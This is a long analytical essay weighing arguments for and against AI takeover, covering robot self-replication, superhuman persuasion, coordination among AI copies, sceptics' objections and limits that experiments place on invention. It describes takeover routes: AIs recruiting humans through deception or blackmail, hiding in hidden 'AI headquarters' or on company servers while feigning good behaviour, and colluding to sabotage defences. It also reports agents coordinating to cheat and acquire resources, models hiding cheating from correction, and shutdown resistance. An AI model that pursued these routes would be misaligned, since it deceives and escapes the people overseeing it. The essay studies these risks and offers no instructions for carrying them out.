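- **From existing factories.** Each year, American manufacturing produces goods worth about half as much as its own plant and machinery, so it would take about two years to reproduce itself. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
- **From the price of a robot.** A humanoid robot costing $100,000 might do $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night, and so pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly raises this to between one and two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one.

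The paper gives a doubling time of about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The doublings would also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If robots follow the same learning curve as the wider economy, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the first three doublings take three years each, the same growth takes almost 16 years, which would give people far longer to respond.

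The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought uses animals to guess how fast machines could reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. Fruit flies are evidence that physics allows such speeds, but not that anyone could design a machine to match them.

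Nanotechnology therefore comes last in this account, whereas it was the AI's first big step in Yudkowsky's 2008 story. Until the second stage is well advanced, people do the physical work and could refuse.

### Why persuasion would come first

On this view, persuasion matters before most inventions do, because an AI without a body needs people to act for it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a classic fear that a persuasive AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself.

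Karnofsky suggested that AIs might recruit their first human helpers by deception or blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge. The helpers could then rent servers and buy property for the AIs. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities would find it hard to spot. Karnofsky called the result an "AI headquarters", where AIs could run safely, make money, develop weapons and build military robots.

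The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point from history. He says the people who did the most damage gained control of large parts of the world by convincing others with words, not by being the physically strongest. He blames the media and Hollywood for the idea that an AI would need robots to take over.

Ord's point shows that gaining power doesn't require a body strong enough to fight, but it is weaker evidence that words alone are enough. Dictators also had parties, salaries to hand out and police to deal with anyone who wasn't convinced, and they often rose during a war or slump they hadn't caused. Many gifted speakers never gained power. An AI could make many more attempts than any one of them, but it would still need an organisation to turn speeches into power.

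An AI might pay for a new technology instead of inventing it. In a simpler version of the argument, the AI invents nothing and doesn't improve itself. It earns money online, hires people, and uses their work to get more money and influence. It stops rival AIs from appearing, and eventually people who do what it wants hold power. The AI in this version is usually a superintelligence, but people of ordinary ability already manage the first few steps.

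Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, explains why hiring could work so well. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest to do and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding deals that benefit both sides. For example, the owner of an empty warehouse might gladly rent it to a company that wants to install servers, and the AI would only have to deceive the owner about who was behind the company.

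*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also argues that political systems wouldn't withstand a superintelligence even if it had no way to develop new technology. Its author has since become more doubtful that superhuman persuasion will come soon. Human ancestors who persuaded others probably had more children, so evolution may have brought people closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. The author isn't sure about this, though, because language models already argue quite well.

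### Linch's case, and a change of mind

Linch (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this view in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by Forethought in December. Linch thinks AI's persuasive skill is within the human range today and could well exceed that of the best humans soon, and that persuasion would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. Linch would rank persuasion near the top of AI safety concerns, while many people in the field treat it as one of many.

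Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which doesn't require magic words that take over a listener's mind. It also covers changing what people expect others to do. If each general comes to believe that all the others support a coup, they can all end up supporting it, even if none of them wanted one at the start. An AI that talked to every general separately would be well placed to create that belief.

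Linch's definition leaves out crude bribes and threats, so an AI that only paid people wouldn't count as a superhuman persuader. This somewhat weakens the argument for watching persuasion, because an AI with ordinary charm and a lot of money could take some of the same routes.

Linch wrote most of the article before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted this report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

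If automated research comes first, an AI could gain persuasive skill by improving itself, as Bostrom imagined. That skill would then result from its power instead of being how it first gained power. The AI would still need people for physical work, so Linch's change of mind affects the order of events more than the importance of persuasion.

### Would the copies work together?

A population of 300 million AIs is dangerous in Karnofsky's sense only if its members act together. He said little about how they would, beyond noting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Sharing a goal is harder than communicating. Even identical copies of one AI may have different goals, if each aims only to complete its own task. For example, a copy doing one company's accounts gains nothing when a copy at another company seizes a server.

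In 2026, AI agents cooperated without anyone asking them to, which makes coordination harder to dismiss. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) wrote that groups of agents had coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. They also wrote that the agents chose leaders and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, and the same caution applies to "leaders" and "sacrifice". The agents were working on similar tasks at one company, so this is still far from AIs across the economy joining forces against people.

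### Would people notice?

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without detection would be logistically impossible.

Even the computing would be hard to hide in one place. An H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations per second and uses roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Ten of Karnofsky's copies could share one chip, so 3 million copies would need 300,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, which is about what a quarter of a million American homes use. Newer chips need less power, but the huge underground population Karnofsky suggests is possible would still need a very large electricity connection.

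Karnofsky's other suggestion avoids this problem. The AIs could stay on the servers of the companies that already run them and pretend to work for those companies, so the electricity bill would look normal. They could also behave well for years while their numbers grew, as most people in an unhappy country do before a revolution. He did expect some warning signs, but he pointed out that civil wars also have warning signs and still often start quickly.

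People would also have to act on what they noticed. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki months before it told the public. People might also depend on the AIs too much by then to turn them off, as the forum post answering Davis noted about his off switch.

### Would other AIs oppose them?

If many companies and governments have capable AIs, those AIs might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that this doesn't help if the AIs have goals that differ from human ones and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans. But he assumes the AIs would work together, which is the point in dispute. Their goals may differ from each other's as much as from people's, and an AI could do better by reporting a plot than by joining it, especially if people offered a reward.

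Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky described a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI that escaped in such a world could copy itself onto rented machines with little competition, whereas in a world already full of AIs, much of the hardware would be in use and many other AIs might oppose it.

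Whether those AIs would be opponents or allies depends on their goals. In a debate hosted by Patel in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs that far exceed humans in number and mental power would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. If most of the 300 million copies were on humanity's side, their numbers would protect people, and a small group of hostile copies would face the same odds that Karnofsky feared humans would face.

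## The case that intelligence does not give this kind of power

Some sceptics don't think anyone can build a general AI, so they expect the question of its power never to arise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are many key innovations away from superintelligence, and that bigger language models won't get them there. He dismissed recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

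That was on 10 September. By late November, METR had reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a mathematician there, working with the company's model Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites both. Newport could still be right, since finding a proof doesn't make an AI superintelligent, but predictions that AI would fall short have fared badly. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

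Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks they have to account for how fast AI is improving. Four other arguments can still hold, at least in part, despite that improvement. Their proponents accept that AI may become far more capable but doubt that it would take power.

### Limits that lie outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first of these in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will arrive over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

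People who make this case care more about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, than about intelligence. A finance minister has a lot of this power, while a much cleverer person with no office, budget or staff has very little.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology has to go through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and then organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they give the example of air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems this causes. Better software wouldn't fix this, because the obstacle is getting a lot of people to agree on a change.

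This is also why they aren't much impressed by self-improvement. Even if an AI could remove its own technical faults by redesigning itself, it couldn't redesign a licensing office or a bank's compliance department. They say that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system. The words "should be" matter because people could also choose to give up these limits.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly adoption can speed up. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly take this as evidence of slow adoption, but they also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. One company had changed a default, so users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits.

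*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the website Lawfare, makes a similar argument about the book's Sable story. "Intelligence is not the same as power," Kraus writes, and he argues that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past. Companies could guard their models' weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap language models could check everything a more capable AI writes for signs of malice. Kraus also doubts that even a superintelligence could develop new weapons quickly, partly because experiments take time.

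Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI would have a large mental advantage in the skills that matter most here. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution on the African savannah would have brought people to the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability has never depended on biology alone. Because people get better by using tools, including AI, they argued that the right comparison is between an AI and a person who also has one.

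That comparison is reasonable as long as the person contributes something. For example, a bank's rule that two officers must sign every large transfer will stop an outsider, however clever, but not an AI that both officers rely on to tell them what they are signing.

The best reply to this argument is that power does come from institutions, but they give it to employees, contractors and software, and will give some to an AI that does useful work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the premise that AI's impacts arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first.

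Narayanan has more recently conceded some of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July conference talk, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he commented on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI was doing, where the highest level of automation still stood at 0%. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. A closed loop in which AI builds its own successors could undermine that control, and he would like regulators to target it.

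The argument therefore depends on people handing over control slowly, not on slow progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and Narayanan points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code without the explosion in output that people had expected. The progress of 2026 hasn't refuted the argument, but METR's findings suggest that the exception Narayanan allows for is getting closer. The argument is strong against a takeover within a week by an AI that starts with nothing, but a good deal weaker against a takeover by AIs that have spent years inside companies and ministries.

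### Would an AI want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that the goals themselves come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which rewarded ancestors who competed for mates, food and rank, so humans have ambition as well as intelligence. In Pinker's view, an engineer building an intelligent machine has no reason to add ambition. As a counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings a desire to conquer, he cited women, who are as intelligent as men but have conquered far less.

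Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

The dispute was still going on in the autumn of 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth.

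Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need one to try to avoid being shut off. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games when it is off, and Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. When Russell made this argument to LeCun in 2019, LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine with a goal like that and no safeguards.

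Suppose an AI has to book one flight. If it uses the airline's website, it succeeds 98% of the time. If it breaks into the airline's computers, it succeeds 90% of the time, because there is a 10% chance that somebody notices and switches it off before it gets a seat. The website gives it a better chance, so it has no use for power over the airline.

Now suppose another AI wants to make as many bookings as it can, for ever. It expects to make a million if it behaves and a billion if it gains control of the world's computers. Even if it has only a 1% chance of gaining control, and makes no bookings if it fails, the attempt yields 10 million bookings on average, ten times as many as behaving. This AI differs from the first because its goal has no upper limit and it has a real chance of gaining control, not because it values power more.

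The argument from instrumental goals establishes that a machine without human drives could still have reason to seize power, which refutes the claim that AI is safe because evolution didn't shape it. It doesn't establish that developers will build such a machine, that seeking power would further the goals of an AI with the abilities it actually has, or that the gain would outweigh its other goals, such as not deceiving its users. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of possible goals, but training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can infer very little from the claim about the goals a trained AI will have.

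The appeal to evolution has a second problem. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition, so a model could pick up human drives without evolving them. Other sceptics provide some evidence for this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) examines six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs of "alien" drives, including blackmail by a Claude model, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The paper points out that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. It offers this as reassurance, since most people aren't dangerous and most chatbots behave well most of the time. But people use blackmail to get power over each other, and if a model can learn that from us, it is hard to see why it couldn't learn to want the power too.

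Pinker's and LeCun's objection doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, so fast progress doesn't count directly against it. Williams's verdict that sceptics can at most dispute the speed and scale of change doesn't apply to it either, because he is judging predictions about how capable AI will become and how much it will transform the world. But the kind of system people build has changed. Kraus notes that companies are already trying to make agents more autonomous and goal-directed, because such agents might be profitable. An agent whose job is to increase a firm's revenue has a goal much closer to "as many bookings as possible" than to "one flight".

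### Could anything count against the claim?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also object to Yudkowsky and Soares's method. They say the two base a theory about today's training methods on parables, and that the theory makes no falsifiable predictions about today's systems. The three have a stake in the answer, because they wrote for Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world.

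Every day millions of people use AIs in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and his co-authors think this should count as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly manner is weak evidence, because developers kept training the models until they had one. Barnett and his co-authors respond by comparing the AIs to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many possible motives fit that behaviour, including a plan to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence.

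The comparison is good but not perfect. We know a lot about a colleague apart from his cookies, including that he is a person. Also, nobody adjusted his brain thousands of times, keeping only the changes that made him look more generous.

A more general defence is that a prediction can be tested only against a rival prediction. People who feared superhuman AI also predicted that machines would become very capable and act as agents. That prediction could have failed against the rival prediction that AI would stall or remain a passive tool. Until such machines exist, though, they have little evidence against someone who expects the same machines but no disaster. This fairly explains why the argument is so hard to settle, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If a theory fits everything anyone could see before the disaster, nobody can tell beforehand whether it is false, and the vagueness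 of its rivals doesn't make it more precise.

Kraus noticed that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. He thought it implausible that the world would be so careless about systems that capable. Less than a year later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and outside evaluators had already been working inside Anthropic, so Kraus looks right on this point. Nobody has seen a takeover, but Sable's takeover is also unnoticed at this stage of the story. The events of 2026 count against details that Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed to be predicting, and hardly at all against their general claim.

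Kraus proposes breaking the claim into questions that people can gather evidence on. He asks how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where one mistake can be fatal. Kraus thinks analogies like these can support either side. One could reply to their comparison with nuclear weapons, for instance, that the predecessors of nuclear weapons were explosives, whereas those of superintelligence so far have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

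Barnett and his co-authors dispute a different analogy, between training and evolution. People like ice cream although evolution never selected for that taste, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally odd tastes in AI. But evolution could change behaviour only through genes, which don't record what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every number in the network directly. On this view, training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. The comparison supports some optimism about ordinary cases, but many children also learn to say what their parents want to hear, and an AI might do the same.

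Kraus's last question matters most for testing the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers get only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on an AI that would succeed if it tried. The three sceptics see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two. They say that Microsoft is too strong for anyone simply to switch off and too weak to conquer the world, and that AIs will also spend time in that middle region. During that time, people can watch for problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became far more obedient without anyone discovering a grand solution to alignment.

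People can correct only the faults they see. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model may learn to stop cheating or learn to hide it, and either would look like progress. Repeated correction works well for aeroplanes partly because aeroplanes don't learn to hide their faults from inspectors.

Correction also takes time, so fast progress threatens this part of the objection more than the others. Williams reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. At the newer pace, developers have about half as long to find and fix the faults at one level of ability before reaching the next. The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares made no risky predictions is no stronger or weaker than it was in 2025.

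Sceptics have a milder version of the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own thesis "almost tautological" to those who share it, and they tell readers not to change their views because of a disappointing model or a breakthrough. But they have named some results that could prove them wrong, including the failure of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Their thesis would also be weaker if AI spread through the economy much faster than they expect.

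### Would defenders keep up?

Some people hoped that AIs would keep each other in check, but Karnofsky replied that the AIs might side together against humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in more detail that humans could defend themselves in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025).

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, then triggers them, killing most people within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings.

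He works through three kinds of attack. For disease, he estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, that fast automatic testing could cut it by three, and that a modest boost to people's immune systems could cut it by 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that defences could together cut transmission by "perhaps 10-20x", which he says would stop even measles. Without any defences, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes less than one new case. A tenfold cut wouldn't be enough, since each case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 more. A weapon's designer would also look for ways around the filters. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because he thinks an AI that already has a strong position might not risk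 an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

He expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run, because a developer can run the same superhuman bug-finder as an attacker and fix everything it finds before releasing the software. In the short run, an attacker with the only copy would find many flaws. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026, so the bug-finder now exists in some form. Whether it favours defence depends on who runs it first and how fast developers fix what it finds.

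To defend against persuasion, Buterin wants people to have their own AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. A person facing a super-persuader would then have a slightly weaker analyst to help them. Giving everyone such an AI by 2027 would be very hard, but he thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

Buterin says his argument assumes that the leading AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not dominate what people read so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

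Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion he started, replied that in his scenario humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AI analyst on your phone would then be no more trustworthy than the AI trying to persuade you. Abram Demski added that AIs would also produce all the filters, tests and patches, and that if the best AIs were colluding, they could do this work badly on purpose. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI keeps up, nobody had already built one that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged.

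Tom Davidson suggested catching such sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and being suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead anyone to act. He said that outsiders can list reforms OpenAI ought to make to limit its own power, but when the company doesn't make them, nobody can build a consensus that this proves bad intent.

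Lukas Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate and share the gains. When another participant suggested that humanity might bribe one of them, Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce the bargain once the AI had no further use for them. That answer seems right for a superintelligence facing unaided humans, but less obvious for AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

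Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the lead. Kokotajlo feared that a defender six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, since putting up factories and equipment takes years. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Buterin explained that the answer depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two AIs start at levels 1.1 and 1.0. If both grow by 10% a year, the leader stays 10% ahead for ever. But suppose an AI's growth rate rises with its level, so that

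d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 × *I*²

where *I* is its level and *t* is in years. After nine years the leader has reached 110 and the other only 10. The same small head start has turned into an elevenfold advantage. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as one project discovering nanotechnology and using it to find every other improvement before anyone else.

Williams's figures for software tasks suggest roughly how much more a six-month delay matters than it used to. When the length of task that AIs could manage doubled every seven months, an AI six months behind the leader could manage tasks about 55% as long as the leader's. With a doubling every three to four months, it can manage tasks 25% to 35% as long. Task length isn't a measure of power, though, and building filters takes as long as it did before.

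Of the four arguments, Buterin's depends most on slow progress. He expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 and wrote that his case becomes more compelling the longer it takes. The faster pace of 2026 therefore weakens his case, though mostly for defences that somebody has to build and install. Buterin also concluded, and Kokotajlo agreed, that people shouldn't assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned. Buterin warned that if that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it.

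## How far invention can go without experiments

Kraus doubted that even a superintelligence could develop new weapons quickly, partly because experiments take time. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, by contrast, an AI does thousands of years of thinking and then needs little more than some proteins ordered by mail. The two sides disagree about how many experiments a much better thinker could skip, and how much faster it could run the rest. Neither believes that thought alone can answer every question about the physical world, or that human researchers already run as few experiments as possible.

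The experiment bottleneck is the limit that physical tests and construction put on the speed of invention. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives its size. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* the number of times faster the thinking becomes. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

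Suppose a new kind of battery takes ten years to invent, six of thinking and four of mixing, building and testing, so that *p* = 0.6. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster does the thinking in about two days. The four years in the laboratory remain, so the project goes only about 2.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. But if the experiments also run ten times faster, the four years shrink to about five months and the whole project goes about 25 times faster.

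The result depends heavily on *p*. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, as it might in a branch of computer science, thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the work 91 times. If it takes up 20%, the work speeds up only 1.25 times. *p* can also change, because better thinking can reduce the number of tests. An AI that needs a tenth as many experiments gains as much as one that runs them ten times faster. Most of the argument is therefore about how much an AI could shorten those four years in the laboratory.

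### Doing without tests, or speeding them up

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a task doesn't shorten the rest. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is 2.5 times faster. They then give several reasons why a clever shopper wouldn't spend the full hour in the shop.

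Some tests are unnecessary because old observations already contain the answer. Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that no one tested it on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and found that the Sun had bent their light as Einstein predicted. They argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

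The claim about Mercury is accurate. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's orbit turns slightly faster than it should, and in November 1915 Einstein's equations accounted for the difference without any adjustment. The figure of eight years is more misleading, because Einstein finished the theory in 1915 and the wait from then was three and a half years. The eight years count from 1911, when he published an earlier, wrong prediction that starlight would bend by half as much. A German expedition set out to test that prediction in 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. Einstein then found the right figure by more thinking, before anyone had tested the first one during an eclipse. The story shows how much a great thinker can do with old data, though Einstein's first answer was still out by a factor of two.

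Gravity is also an unusually favourable case. Planets move through nearly empty space, where little disturbs them, and astronomers had centuries of records. A chemist who wants to know whether a battery coating will peel off after a thousand charges has neither advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a civilisation with space flight could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites, though it would first have had to build the satellites.

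An AI could also replace one slow test with many quick ones. Suppose the reliable test of a drug takes a year, and a quick one takes a day but is right only 70% of the time. If a laboratory ran 25 quick tests at once and went with the majority, it would be right about 98% of the time, provided the errors were independent. Often the errors aren't independent. If the quick test uses cells in a dish, and the drug becomes poisonous only after the liver breaks it down, all 25 tests will give the same wrong answer.

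Combining tests can save even more. A laboratory can find one contaminated bottle among 1,000 with only ten tests, all run at the same time. It numbers the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares one sample for each digit. Each sample gets a drop from every bottle whose number has a 1 in that position, so the samples that test positive show where the 1s are in the contaminated bottle's number. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to prefer complicated experiments of this kind, since it can untangle the results with little effort. But the method works only if the laboratory already knows that exactly one bottle is contaminated and that mixing won't hide the contamination.

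Better instruments are the most promising of these routes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory making a single bacterium that produces every drug an AI wants to try, or one that takes instructions by radio, though designing either would be a research project itself. Their real example is the Human Genome Project, which planned to read human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they say it mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment.

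By those figures the project took 13 years instead of 15, a speed-up of about 15%, and its planners had counted on better machines from the start. Most of the raw data was produced in little more than a year before the first draft in June 2000. Closing gaps and correcting errors took almost three more years. About 8% of the genome was still missing then, and nobody published a complete version until 2022. The better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument came after the project ended, when new machines cut the time to read one person's genome to about a day. Those machines also took years of laboratory work to develop. And no instrument can shorten a delay that comes from the thing under study. For example, measuring how many patients survive ten years after treatment takes ten years.

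An inventor who can't tell which of several theories is right can build something that works under all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first GPS satellites had two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. The actual history differs slightly but supports their point. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock's drift was within about 1% of Einstein's prediction, and then switched it on. Preparing for every possibility was easy because there were only two. A design with ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties would have to work under 1,024 combinations.

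Yudkowsky and Soares also point to space probes, which engineers plan far more carefully than software because they can't keep launching new versions. People do think harder when tests are expensive. But engineers also build probes largely from parts they understand, and spend years shaking, heating and freezing the probes on the ground before launch.

Together these replies make a good case that the laboratory work would shrink. A tenfold reduction seems believable where tests are small and machines can run them, but much less believable where someone has to build a factory or wait for results in patients. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster could then speed up invention 25 times in one field and 2.5 times in another.

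### What a computer can work out

The other way to avoid laboratory experiments is to simulate them. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons in ordinary matter, and in principle those equations determine all of chemistry. But the computation needed to solve them exactly generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations.

In one of the most trusted methods for simulating molecules, the computation required rises with the seventh power of the molecule's size. A molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much computation, and a million times more computing power would allow a molecule only about seven times larger. Density functional theory takes less computation, which rises with roughly the third power of size, so the same increase in computing power would allow a system about 100 times larger. But its errors can be bigger than the energy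 differences that decide which reaction happens. At room temperature, an error of about 3% of the energy that holds two carbon atoms together can change the predicted ratio of two competing reactions by a factor of 50.

Long simulations also take a lot of computation. A simulation that follows individual atoms moves forward in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold would require about a trillion steps.

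In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times more precise, and forecasting 40 days further ahead requires measurements about a million times more precise. Even a much more intelligent forecaster couldn't get that precision without the measurements.

Inventors can get around some of this. Engineers prefer designs that don't depend on the details, just as we can know the temperature at which a kettle will boil without predicting the path of any one water molecule. Researchers have also found versions of the accurate methods that need less computation for many molecules. They train neural networks to imitate slow calculations with a tiny fraction of the computation, and these networks sometimes work on chemistry unlike anything in their training data. However,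 the networks reproduce the errors of the calculations they learned from, and finding those errors requires measurements of real molecules.

### Would it work the first time?

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* applies these limits to Yudkowsky's scenario. It accepts that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time. But the engineer builds it from chips that people have already tested separately, and nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. To get one, an AI would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The AI would also have trouble disguising the work, since experiments on unrelated things would teach it very little about nanomachines.

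The post doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because there are probably much easier ways to kill people than with nanobots, and an AI could gain control of human institutions without them. But an AI that depends on human laboratories for years can't simply replace everybody, which gives people time to study and correct it. The post also names developments that would weaken its argument, such as more automated factories, humanoid robots and perhaps quantum computers.

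Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. He had claimed only that it could solve special cases, and ordinary machine learning later did much better.

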